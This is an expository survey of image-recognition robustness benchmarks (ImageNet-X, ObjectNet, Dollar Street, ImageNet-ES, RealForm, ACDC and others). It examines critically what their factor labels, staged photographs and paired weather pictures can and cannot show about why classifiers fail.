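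Only one annotator labelled each picture, so nobody knows how often two people would tick the same factors. Annotators ticked pattern for 31% of the validation pictures but 57% of the training pictures, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets have similar distributions of factors is clearly wrong for pattern. Some of the difference may be real, but it is at least as likely that annotators applied a looser standard to the training pictures. Some factors are also hard to tell apart. A car with zebra stripes has an unusual texture in OOD-CV, but would probably count as having an unusual pattern in ImageNet-X.

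The top factor depends on how people word their descriptions. Colour is the top factor for nearly half of the pictures in which annotators ticked it, while multiple objects is the top factor for only 2% of the pictures in which they ticked it. This is probably because people describe colours with words close in meaning to "colour", but describe a second object by naming it, as in "cat beside a lamp", which contains nothing close to "multiple objects". The 41 pictures with multiple objects as their top factor are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative selection.

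### Which factors go with mistakes

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the labels to test about 2,200 models, including convolutional networks and transformers, models trained with and without class labels, and models trained with methods intended to make them more robust. In all these groups, texture, subcategory and occlusion had the highest error ratios. For a vision transformer (ViT) with 84% accuracy overall, the ratios for these three factors were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about a third of the pictures with each factor wrong, compared with 16% overall. Pose, brightness, pattern and partial views had low ratios.

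Some of these ratios are imprecise because the groups are small. For the 283 texture pictures, the measured ratio of 2.1 has a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 2.4. For the 80 pictures of objects blocked by other objects (occlusion), the range is about 1.4 to 2.7. Texture is clearly harder than average, but the order of the three hardest factors is uncertain. The researchers also broke the results down by type of object and found that occlusion was the ViT's worst factor for boats and snakes. However, 80 pictures spread over 17 types leave about five for each, which is too few to support such a finding.

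The error ratio for pose is low because of which pictures the pose group contains. If every ticked factor counts, the group contains 80% of all pictures, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.25 even if the model makes all its mistakes there. Counting only each picture's top factor removes this limit, but pose tends to become the top factor when nothing more striking sets a picture apart, so the group consists largely of ordinary photographs. Its low ratio shows that models classify objects accurately despite everyday changes of viewpoint, but it provides little evidence about unusual poses, such as cars lying on their roofs. This helps to explain why benchmarks disagree about pose.

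The mix of classes also differs between factor groups, as in OOD-CV. Dogs vary more than other classes in pose and background and less in colour, pattern and shape. Clothing and household appliances vary more in colour and pattern. A model's pose score therefore also reflects how well it tells dog breeds apart.

### Colour jitter, cropping and blur

Comparing finished models cannot show what makes them differ, because they differ in many ways at once. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained ResNet-50 many times with the same settings and data order, varying only the strength of one kind of data augmentation and the random seed. They then looked for statistically significant changes in the error ratios.

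Colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours and brightness of training pictures, lowered the error ratios for colour and darker lighting but raised the one for pose. Random cropping, which shows the model only part of each picture, lowered the ratios for pose, partial views and pattern but raised the one for subcategory. Blurring the training pictures lowered the ratios for texture and subcategory, perhaps because it removes fine surface detail, but raised the one for pose. The researchers conclude that augmentation often has side effects on unrelated factors.

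The design is good, but the error ratio exaggerates such side effects because it divides the error rate on one factor by the overall error rate. Suppose a model gets 25% of all pictures wrong and 20% of the pose pictures wrong, a ratio of 0.80. If colour jitter reduces mistakes on colour enough to lower the overall error rate to 24%, the pose ratio rises to 0.83, even though the model does as well on pose as before. A higher ratio therefore doesn't prove that colour jitter made the model worse at recognising objects in unusual poses. Comparing accuracy on pose pictures with and without colour jitter would show whether it did.

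### Whether overall accuracy already predicts the factor scores

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy for 209 models, and found that models with similar overall accuracy had very similar factor scores. More training data raised accuracy on all factors. Methods designed to improve robustness, such as special augmentation schemes, made no significant difference beyond that. If overall accuracy predicts all sixteen factor scores, there seems little point in collecting them.

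They reply that the pattern is partly inevitable. A model that classifies every validation picture correctly also scores 100% on every factor, so factor scores must rise as overall accuracy approaches 100%. They argue that researchers should compare how a model's errors are distributed over the factors, which the error ratio measures.

This reply is convincing for pose and background, which make up so much of the test set that their scores have to follow overall accuracy. It is much weaker for texture, because a model could misclassify all 283 texture pictures and lose less than 0.6 points of overall accuracy. Texture scores therefore don't have to line up so closely, so the agreement between models is a real finding.

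The error ratios do not support the argument either, at least for these models, because they were much the same for models trained with labels, without labels, on more data or with robustness methods. One of the larger differences was for multiple objects, where the ratio was 2.03 for ResNet-50 and 1.22 for SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels. But that group had only 41 pictures, so a few answers could account for much of the gap.

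Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, made a cleaner comparison by choosing a ViT and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, that both scored 85.5% on ImageNet after training with labels. The two models' error ratios differed noticeably only for style and for objects blocked by a person, both small groups of images, so the design of the network again hardly affected the kinds of mistakes it made. Texture had the highest ratio for every model tested, including two CLIP models. The CLIP models had lower ratios on many factors, but their overall accuracy was also far lower.

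Larger differences appear when models have learned from different kinds of data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures from scratch, correcting wrong labels. They also marked some special properties, including renditions such as toys and drawings, objects visible only in a mirror or in water, and objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture. The table gives accuracy on pictures that contain a single ImageNet class. SigLIP 2 learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP did, and EfficientNetV2 is a convolutional network trained with class labels. Qwen3-VL is a language model that also takes pictures as input.

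| Model | All single-class pictures | Renditions (410) | Reading needed (284) | Reflections (228) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.9% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| DINOv3 | 89.0% | 81.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 74.6% | 91.6% | 77.2% |

The first three models are within half a point of each other in overall accuracy, but SigLIP 2 and EfficientNetV2 are 14 points apart on pictures where the answer depends on reading. Qwen3-VL beats EfficientNetV2 on these pictures by almost ten points, despite being nearly 13 points behind overall. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. So overall accuracy predicts factor scores well among models that learned similar things from similar pictures, as most of the 209 did, but not when one model has learned a relevant skill that another lacks. The models differ little on reflections,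 so a separate score is more useful for some properties than for others.

The hard factors in ImageNet-X are also those on which ImageNet's labels are most often wrong. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the pictures that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers missed, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. Part of each high error ratio is therefore probably due to wrong labels.

### Clothes and shop fronts sorted by recorded attributes

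Some photographs already come with information about how they were taken or what they show. Researchers can use this information to choose a training set in which several attributes are fixed and test sets in which one of them changes. Hendrycks and colleagues built two benchmarks this way in 2020.

DeepFashion Remixed uses DeepFashion2, a set of clothing photographs labelled for size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom. The task is to identify every item of clothing in a picture from 13 types. The 48,000 training pictures show clothes of medium size in the picture, with medium occlusion, from one viewpoint and without zoom. Each of eight test sets changes one of these attributes. A ResNet-50's mean average precision was 77.6% in distribution and averaged 55.1% over the eight shifted sets.

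| Attribute changed | One direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small: 39.4% | Large: 73.0% |
| Occlusion | Slight or none: 51.5% | Heavy: 41.2% |
| Viewpoint | Not worn: 50.5% | Worn, seen from another side: 63.2% |
| Zoom | Medium: 48.7% | Large: 73.3% |

Two of these results are strange if each set differs from the training pictures in only one attribute. Clothes with little or nothing in front of them should be easier to recognise than partly hidden ones, but the score fell by 26 points. Medium zoom was much harder than large zoom, although it is closer to the training condition. The sets may contain different mixtures of clothes. Unobstructed pictures might show more dresses and fewer jackets, for example. This explanation is more likely than the model having adapted too closely to the training pictures, which would not easily explain the result for zoom. Mean average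 precision also depends on how common each type of clothing is in the test set, so fixing the four recorded attributes did not make the sets comparable in other respects.

None of the methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried closed the gap. Scores on the shifted sets rose roughly in step with the in-distribution score. Erasing random rectangles from training pictures, which imitates occlusion, raised the heavy-occlusion score by only 1.4 points, and style transfer raised it by 2.0. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised scores by an average of 3.2 points over the eight sets, but nearly half of the total improvement came from a 12.5-point rise in the score for clothes that nobody was wearing.

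StreetView StoreFronts, which varies the country, year and camera, has 200,000 training pictures and about 10,000 in each test set. A detection program cut the shop fronts out of Street View pictures, and the model had to classify each as one of 20 types of business, such as bakery or dentist. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% in distribution, 27.7% on pictures from 2017, 28.3% on pictures from 2018, 28.6% with the old camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. With test sets of this size, chance could easily produce the differences for 2017 and 2018. The difference for the old camera is slightly larger than chance would easily produce, and the difference for France is far larger. The best augmentation method, AugMix, reduced the error rate in France only to 55.4%.

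Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of this dataset for only 30 days, so they tested augmentation methods but not larger or pretrained models. They found no consistent visible sign of the year or camera in the pictures, which fits the small differences. The recorded attributes cannot show whether architecture, signs or something else caused most of the errors for France.

### Household photographs and income

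Earlier work had shown that classifiers do worse on pictures from poorer homes. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why by adding factor labels to Dollar Street, a collection of about 38,000 photographs of everyday objects from homes in 54 countries, with each household's income. In their experiments, a CLIP model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) was 25.7% lower for low-income than for high-income homes.

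Ten annotators in South East Asia labelled about 14,000 of the pictures with the sixteen factors from ImageNet-X, again by comparing each picture with three prototypes. Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The main exception was texture, which annotators ticked for 10.2% of low-income pictures, 4.2% of medium-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones.

Texture was also the factor most strongly associated with CLIP's mistakes on low-income pictures, with an error ratio of 2.7, followed by occlusion at 2.2 and darker lighting at 1.9. (Gustafson and colleagues subtract 1 from these ratios.) In high-income homes, small objects had the highest ratio, at 3.8. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of classes whose mix of factors changed most with income, such as roofs and ceilings, as for the quarter whose mix changed least.

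Pictures with a texture label are 10% of the low-income pictures and, with a ratio of 2.7, account for about 28% of CLIP's mistakes on them. If CLIP did as well on the texture-labelled pictures as on the other low-income ones, it would make about a fifth fewer mistakes in low-income homes, which is a rough estimate of how much texture could explain.

Gustafson and colleagues tested the texture explanation by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. The second model's top-5 accuracy was 0.8 points higher overall and 4.1 points higher on low-income pictures with a texture label (29.3% against 25.2%), as expected if texture were part of the cause. However, the published counts list 3,842 low-income pictures, of which about 390 would have a texture label, so the gain is 16 pictures at most. The gain was 3.0 points for African pictures with the label and only 0.6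 for Asian ones.

The researchers also checked other explanations for the gap, but accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution and only a weak one with the number of training pictures per class. Income and region are harder to separate, because more than half of the African pictures come from low-income homes and none of the European ones do. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) partly resolves this by looking only at the 2,221 Dollar Street pictures from India. The average accuracy of six recognition systems still rose with income there, so the gap is not just a difference between countries.

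Another problem is that annotators disagreed with the original class name for 18% of the pictures. The photographers had chosen these names, sometimes according to what an object is used for. Gustafson and colleagues asked people in several countries about the disputed pictures. People from the picture's own region rejected the name 49% of the time, and others rejected it 47% of the time, so regional differences in language are probably not the main reason for the disagreement. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) replaces object names with descriptions of what each object is for. In its tests, the scores for how well CLIP matched pictures to text still generally rose with household income.

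Newer models have reduced the gap only slightly. *DINOv3* reports accuracies of 90.9% for high-income and 69.6% for low-income homes, a gap of 21.3 points, compared with 23.1 for DINOv2. The model's accuracy was 76.7% for Africa and 90.7% for Europe. In *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict performance on new data, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to rank higher on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the models that the method favoured gained more points on high-income homes than on low-income ones, so choosing generally better models may not close the gap.

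### Association and cause

Factor labels show where a model's mistakes are concentrated, so researchers can use them to decide which pictures to inspect first or collect more of. A factor that is rare among the mistakes cannot explain many of them. To show that a factor causes mistakes, researchers also have to rule out confounds.

It is difficult to isolate the effect of one factor because the factors overlap. Annotators ticked an average of 3.2 factors per picture on Dollar Street. In ImageNet-X, a different subcategory often comes with a different shape, and an object that fills the picture often extends beyond its edge. A researcher could compare pictures of the same class that differ in only one tick, but ImageNet-X has too few pictures for some factors. Texture is the top factor in only 283 pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so most classes have no such picture. Changing the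 training, as in the colour-jitter and texture experiments, gives better evidence about cause, but it can change more in the model than its reliance on one factor.

Sofas on Dollar Street show how an association between a factor and model errors can mislead. Among African pictures of sofas, texture had an error ratio of 8.2, by far the highest of any factor. Sofas were also among the most disputed classes, and people rejected the name 78% of the time when asked about a disputed picture. Suppose a family labels a wooden bench as its sofa. An annotator comparing it with three upholstered prototypes would tick texture, and a model that answers "bench" would be marked wrong. This would count as a texture error, although the model had recognised the object correctly.

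## Photographs staged for the test: turntables, household objects and camera settings

In staged capture, researchers set a factor such as pose themselves instead of searching for photographs in which it is unusual. For example, they turn an object by a known angle and photograph it again. They know the factor's value before they take the picture, so they don't need annotators to work out later what sets the picture apart. They can also photograph the same object in every condition, which gives them the paired photographs that OOD-CV and ImageNet-X lack.

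Staging photographs limits the variety of objects. Some projects accept this limit and photograph a few hundred objects very thoroughly. Others pay people to take pictures at home, or re-photograph existing pictures under controlled light.

### Toys and household objects in the laboratory

Laboratory datasets offer the most control. NORB, an early example, shows toys from preset angles under preset lighting. CORe50 consists of videos of hand-held household objects, and the real-image part of MPI3D shows simple shapes moved by a robotic arm.

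*What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes iLab-20M, one of the largest sets. Borji, Izadi and Itti put miniature toys from 16 categories, such as cars and boats, on a turntable. Eleven cameras on an arch photographed each toy at 8 rotation angles, in 5 lighting conditions and with 3 focus settings, which gives 11 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 pictures of each toy on each background. The full set has more than 20 million pictures. Because it contains every combination, a researcher can pick two pictures of the same toy that differ only in lighting.

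The set has far fewer toys than pictures. Each category has between 25 and 160 toys, and each toy appears on at least 14 backgrounds. The 26 boats alone account for at least 480,000 pictures. If a model recognises 21 of the 26 boats from the side, its failure rate is 19%, but the 95% confidence interval for boats of this kind runs from about 9% to 38%, and more pictures of the same 26 boats would not narrow it. The set is also of little use for testing context. The backgrounds are printed satellite images that suit the toy, with cars on roads and boats on water, so a model that recognises boats by the water around them would do well.

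*OOWL500* (2021) uses real objects instead of toys. A drone photographed 500 everyday objects, 20 from each of 25 classes such as backpacks and teddy bears, from 8 directions 45 degrees apart. It took 30 pictures of each object from each direction, or 120,000 in all. Pictures of the same object from the same direction still differ in blur, exposure, noise and the object's position in the frame, because a drone does not hold still. These flaws make the pictures hard for classifiers trained on earlier datasets. *OOWL500* attributes this to ImageNet's bias towards "professional quality" shots, since people choose which of their pictures to post. A single drone picture from an odd angle therefore tests the effect of these flaws as well as pose. Averaging results over the 30 pictures from each direction measures the effect of pose better, provided the pictures are about equally blurred from every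 direction.

*The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) shows why full coverage of viewing angles is useful. Toybox contains videos of objects making full turns around set axes, while ImageNet covers angles very unevenly. The common views in ImageNet also differ widely between categories, depending on how adults usually encounter the object. A view from above could be ordinary for one class and out-of-distribution for another, so researchers need to define unusual poses separately for each class.

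### ObjectNet: assigned poses in people's homes

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) gave up some of this control to get many more objects. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph their own belongings with their phones. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.

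The workers never saw a sample photograph, because it might have led them to pick a similar object. The phone displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box to the required position. The box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide, and workers could match it to within about 20 degrees.

Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes of portable household objects. Of the pictures submitted, 23% showed an object on a screen instead of a real one, 20% came from centralised workplaces where many workers would have used the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to tune a model.

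Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95% when asked which objects were in each scene. The drop was not noticeably smaller for the newer, better networks. All six networks predate foundation models, so these results don't show how current models perform.

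### What the ObjectNet drop measures

Random assignment breaks the usual links between an object and its setting. The software is as likely to assign a frying pan to the bedroom as to the kitchen, so a model cannot raise its score by recognising kitchens. ObjectNet is therefore good at removing a bias that inflates scores on web photographs. But the overall drop in scores does not isolate the effect of any one factor, because rotation, viewpoint and room all vary at once. The pictures also differ from ImageNet's in ways the software did not assign, including phone cameras, household lighting and the objects people own.

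Barbu and colleagues argue that the three assigned factors, not these other differences, make ObjectNet hard. As evidence, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures, as a one-off exception to the licence. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points, but that gain seems to be measured from a model trained on a single picture per class. ResNet-152 had already learned the shared classes from ImageNet, so it had less to gain. The small improvement does show that retraining the last layer on phone pictures was not enough to adapt the network, but it does not show which of the remaining differences caused the errors.

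Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had tested classifiers on whole scenes with several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the classes shared with ImageNet and tested networks on the cropped pictures.

Accuracy on the crops was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures. When Borji ran his own code on both versions, the gain was 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer because he processed both versions the same way. However, his scores for whole pictures were lower than Barbu's, which left more room for improvement. The gain was especially large for bananas, where one network's accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), an account of classifiers pretrained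 on larger datasets, also reports a clear improvement on ObjectNet crops.

Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing its surroundings, so either change could explain the gain. Drawing the box by hand also gives the model the object's location, and finding the object is part of the task in a cluttered room. Borji estimates that even the largest gain would leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from the problems he found with the test images and labels: wrong labels, objects that people could hardly recognise, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets.

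### Whether ObjectNet can give factor scores

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by factor. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They ranked the conditions separately within each class and then averaged over the classes, so the best room might be the kitchen for teapots and the bedroom for T-shirts.

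This method produces a gap even if the room makes no difference at all. The shared classes have 164 pictures each on average, or about 41 per room. With an accuracy of 29%, chance alone gives the score for one room a standard deviation of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

The best of four such scores exceeds the worst by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, which is nearly 15 points. Accuracy varies between classes, from under 5% for plates to over 60% for safety pins, which lowers the expected gap to perhaps 13 points. Chance could therefore explain almost all of the reported gap for rooms. For the three viewpoints, the same calculation gives an expected gap of 9 or 10 points, compared with the reported 15. The gap for rotations is even harder to interpret, because some rotations have very few pictures per class.

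Barbu and colleagues add that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if one keeps only the best-scoring conditions. This has the same problem, because choosing conditions by their test scores also selects those in which the model scored well by chance.

A better analysis would decide before the test which conditions are usual for each class, such as the kitchen for frying pans and the bedroom for pillows. It could then compare all pictures taken in a usual room with all those taken elsewhere. Each room has about 4,600 pictures of the shared classes, enough to detect a difference of two or three points. Random assignment would make the comparison largely fair, although the researchers discarded nearly half of the submitted pictures, and probably more in some conditions than in others. Rotation has a further confound, because many workers held up objects that would not balance in the assigned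 position, which makes pictures of odd poses more likely to include a hand.

The necessary labels exist, since Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, viewpoint and rotation assigned to each picture and offer annotations with the dataset. However, the description of Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, a resized copy, lists the matching ImageNet classes but does not mention labels for the three factors. Each original picture has a red border that helps developers keep ObjectNet out of their training data. According to the same description, this border is two pixels wide, not one as documented, so trimming a single pixel would leave a red frame around every test picture.

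### ImageNet-ES: one picture under many camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, addressed the shortage of objects by displaying existing pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographing the screen. The pictures were already labelled, and only the lighting and the camera settings changed between photographs of the same picture. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-ES, for "environment" and "sensor".

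They started with 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and used half of them for testing. They photographed each test picture with the ceiling lamps on and off. In each lighting condition, they took five shots with the camera's automatic exposure and one with every combination of three values for three manual settings:

- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light: 250, 2,000 or 16,000. Higher values also add noise.
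- Shutter speed, the time for which the sensor collects light: 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second.
- Aperture, the size of the lens opening: f/5, f/9 or f/16, where a larger number means a smaller opening.

This gives 54,000 manual and 10,000 automatic test photographs. With the validation photographs, which cover 64 combinations of settings, the full set has 202,000.

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced the successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to test whether the results depended on the glowing screen. They photographed prints of 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet pictures in six lighting conditions with the same manual settings, producing 192,000 photographs.

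The table gives accuracy on both sets, as measured for the 2025 paper. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and SwinV2 is a transformer trained on ImageNet. The manual columns show averages over all 27 combinations.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
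| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP, largest tested | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2, largest tested | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

The largest DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models learned from far more pictures than ResNet-50 and lost much less accuracy on the screen photographs. The two are almost equally accurate on the original pictures. On prints photographed with automatic exposure, which is how most people use a camera, DINOv2 still lost 32 points and OpenCLIP lost 49, leaving them 17 points apart.

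In the 2024 tests, photographing a screen did not by itself lower the scores of the largest OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models much. With the best manual setting for each model, OpenCLIP scored 94.7%, the same as on the originals, and DINOv2 scored half a point below its original score. Their losses therefore come from exposure and lighting. ResNet-50 stayed 6 points below its original score even with its best setting, so some of its drop probably comes from the re-photographing.

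Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits people better than models, because every model they tested scored lower with it than on the original pictures, and much higher with the best manual setting. On the screen photographs, ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B even scored lower with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. On the prints, every model in the table scored higher with automatic exposure than with the average manual one, so the problem may be specific to the screen. A camera facing a bright screen in a dark room may brighten the whole scene and overexpose the screen, which would not happen with a print. This explanation is a guess, because the two sets also differ in lighting.

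### What the camera settings can isolate

The three manual settings change almost the same thing in these photographs. The brightness of a photograph depends on

ISO × t / N²

where t is the shutter time in seconds and N is the aperture number. In ordinary photography, a slow shutter also blurs moving objects and a wide aperture blurs the background. A still, flat picture has no movement and no depth, so here the settings mainly affect brightness and noise. From the darkest to the brightest combination, the formula gives a factor of about 160,000, so many of the photographs must be nearly black or nearly white.

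The averages for the manual settings therefore partly measure how many useless photographs the set contains. Baek and colleagues note that some photographs have lost essential features, and they removed unrecognisable ones from a training experiment but not from the test averages. Testing people on the photographs from each setting would show how many are still recognisable.

The individual photographs are more informative than the averages because a researcher can choose which pairs to compare. At the same aperture, photographs taken at ISO 250 for a quarter of a second and at ISO 2,000 for a sixtieth differ in brightness by less than a factor of two. Most of the remaining difference is noise, so comparing a model's answers over the 1,000 test pictures would come close to isolating the effect of noise. A researcher can also compare photographs taken with the lamps on and off. With automatic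 exposure, this changed the accuracy of the models tested by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, but a screen produces its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it would affect a real object.

Training on simulated damage is a poor substitute for training on these photographs. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with AugMix and a similar method, DeepAugment. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted pictures, rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with ImageNet-ES validation photographs, without digital changes to colour, raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%. The training and test photographs came from the same camera and screen, so the network may have learned the look of that studio as well as tolerance for bad exposure.

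Several later experiments choose camera settings to suit the model. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a mid-sized CLIP model that scored 87.6% on the originals. With automatic exposure, it scored 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints. The best methods that adapt the model to a finished photograph raised these scores only to 58.2% and 41.7%. Their method takes 27 photographs, selects those whose features most resemble ordinary ImageNet pictures and takes a vote among the model's predictions for them, which raised the scores to 87.9% and 67.3%. The comparison is uneven because this method uses 27 photographs instead of one, but it indicates that most of the loss on the screen photographs occurs when the camera records the picture, and that later processing recovers little of that loss.

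Both versions of ImageNet-ES consist of photographs of flat pictures, so the shadows and highlights on the pictured objects are fixed. A lamp cannot cast a new shadow across a pictured teapot, for example. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest real objects as a more realistic alternative. The sets are therefore good evidence about exposure and noise, but weak evidence about how lighting changes the look of a solid object.

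### RealForm: the same figure on screen and paper

Photographing a flat picture is no limitation when users would do the same, as when students photograph printed homework or people photograph slides. In *Lost in Reality*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) test such cases with RealForm, a benchmark for *vision-language models*, which answer written questions about pictures. They ask a model the same question about a clean digital figure and about a real-world version of it, and call the drop in accuracy the *form gap*.

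Only the figure is photographed, and the question stays as digital text. Several earlier benchmarks also photographed the question, so a model could have answered wrongly because it misread the words. On two of those benchmarks, some models scored higher on the photographs than on the clean originals.

RealForm has two parts and consists mostly of composite images. RealForm-Syn contains 4,551 composites based on 1,580 questions about charts, diagrams and mathematical figures. The researchers used an image generator to produce 15 kinds of empty sheets, screens and projected slides, then used software to warp the original figures onto them without redrawing any labels or numbers. RealForm-Real contains 167 photographs and covers 120 of the questions, 20 from each of six source benchmarks. Each question has a photograph of its figure on one of three types of screen, and 47 also have a photograph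 of the figure on folded, crumpled or bent paper.

| Models | Drop on composites | Drop on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 23 open models | 7.6 to 15.0 points | 12.4 points on average |
| Three strongest closed models | 1.6 to 4.4 points | 1.2 to 3.0 points |

The open models range from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, but size did little to prevent losses, as the largest still lost 10.6 points on the composites. A fourth closed model, GPT-6-Luna, lost 14.6 points, so being closed did not prevent a large loss either. A drop of 12.4 points is about 21 of the 167 photographs, and a drop of 1.2 to 3.0 points is two to five. The open models' average loss is too large to dismiss as chance, but there are too few photographs to tell whether the best closed models lose anything.

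The open models lost an average of 11.7 points on composites of the same questions and media, close to the 12.4 they lost on real photographs. This supports using the composites to look for causes, since each is labeled with the conditions in the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, lost 21.8 points when the picture was sideways or upside down and 7.3 when it was upright. It lost 19.1 points on figures with very small text and 8.9 on those with large text. Figures with small text probably also contain more detail, so text size may not be the whole cause. Two judge models had removed upright composites that were as easy to read as the clean figure, so the average drop is larger than it would be for a random selection.

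The real photographs vary in screen, viewpoint and lighting at the same time, and some also vary in the state of the paper. Each has a clean counterpart, so comparing the two isolates the overall effect of photographing a figure fairly well, but it cannot show how much of that effect comes from each factor.

Fan and colleagues reduced the losses by having small models practise on altered figures while a larger model that saw the clean version guided their answers. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the real photographs rose from 51.2% to 59.9%. On the composites, the form gap narrowed only from 13.1 to 12.0 points, so most of the model's gain there came from reading figures better in general. On MathReal, a separate set of 175 school problems that users had photographed with their phones, the gap shrank much more, from 12.3 to 4.1 points, or by about 14 problems.

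## The same place photographed in different weather

Paired photographs work better for weather than for most other factors, because a car can return to the same street in fog, rain, snow or darkness and photograph the same buildings, signs and lanes. By contrast, the weather photographs that Zhao and colleagues found on the web for OOD-CV show different objects in different places.

Most of the paired datasets come from research on driving, where the usual task is *semantic segmentation*. The model assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, sky or person. For each class, the score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

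IoU = pixels that the model and the annotators both gave this class / pixels that either of them gave it

The mIoU is the mean intersection over union (IoU) across all classes, usually 19, so a rare class such as trucks counts as much as the road. Models are usually trained on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street scenes photographed in good weather in Central European cities, so Cityscapes is the reference distribution for most of the results below.

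### How ACDC pairs and labels its pictures

*ACDC* (2021), by Sakaridis and colleagues, has 4,006 pictures taken in adverse conditions, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Each is paired with a picture of the same scene in normal conditions. The researchers drove in Switzerland so that the streets would resemble those in Cityscapes.

They matched the pictures by GPS. For each adverse frame i on a drive, a program chose a frame A(i) from a normal drive so as to minimise the total distance

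Σ ‖pᵢ − r₍A(i)₎‖

where p and r are the recorded positions on the two drives. A later adverse frame could never get an earlier normal frame than the one before it, which stops the matches from jumping back and forth when the GPS readings are noisy.

Annotators labelled each adverse picture in two stages. First they worked without the normal counterpart and left unclear pixels blank. Then they consulted the counterpart and the picture's source video, and spent up to 20 minutes filling in what they could, starting with road users and distant objects. ACDC marks the pixels labelled in this second stage as *invalid*, meaning that the picture alone does not show clearly what they are. In all, 84.9% of the pixels have a clear label, 7.5% have a label but are invalid, and 7.5% have no label.

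Each picture taken in adverse conditions is paired with a picture of the same place in normal conditions. The fog and snow pictures may show different streets, so they can't be treated as pairs when comparing fog with snow.

### What still changes between two drives

The two pictures in a pair differ in more than the weather:

- Traffic. The second picture has different cars and pedestrians, so only the fixed parts of the scene are really paired.
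- Leaves. Snow falls in winter, while the normal drive may show trees in full leaf.
- Time of day. Fog is common in the early morning, and a clear afternoon has harder shadows from another direction.
- Wet glass. Raindrops on the lens or windscreen blur parts of the picture that the rain in the air would leave readable.
- Exposure. Slower shutter speeds and higher ISO values at night add motion blur and noise.
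- Alignment. GPS is often wrong by a few metres. If the second picture is taken 5 metres further on, a sign that was 20 metres away appears a third larger.

Some of these differences are a problem only for certain questions. A car maker wants to know the whole effect of driving at night, including the blur, but a researcher studying darkness alone has to treat the blur as a confound.

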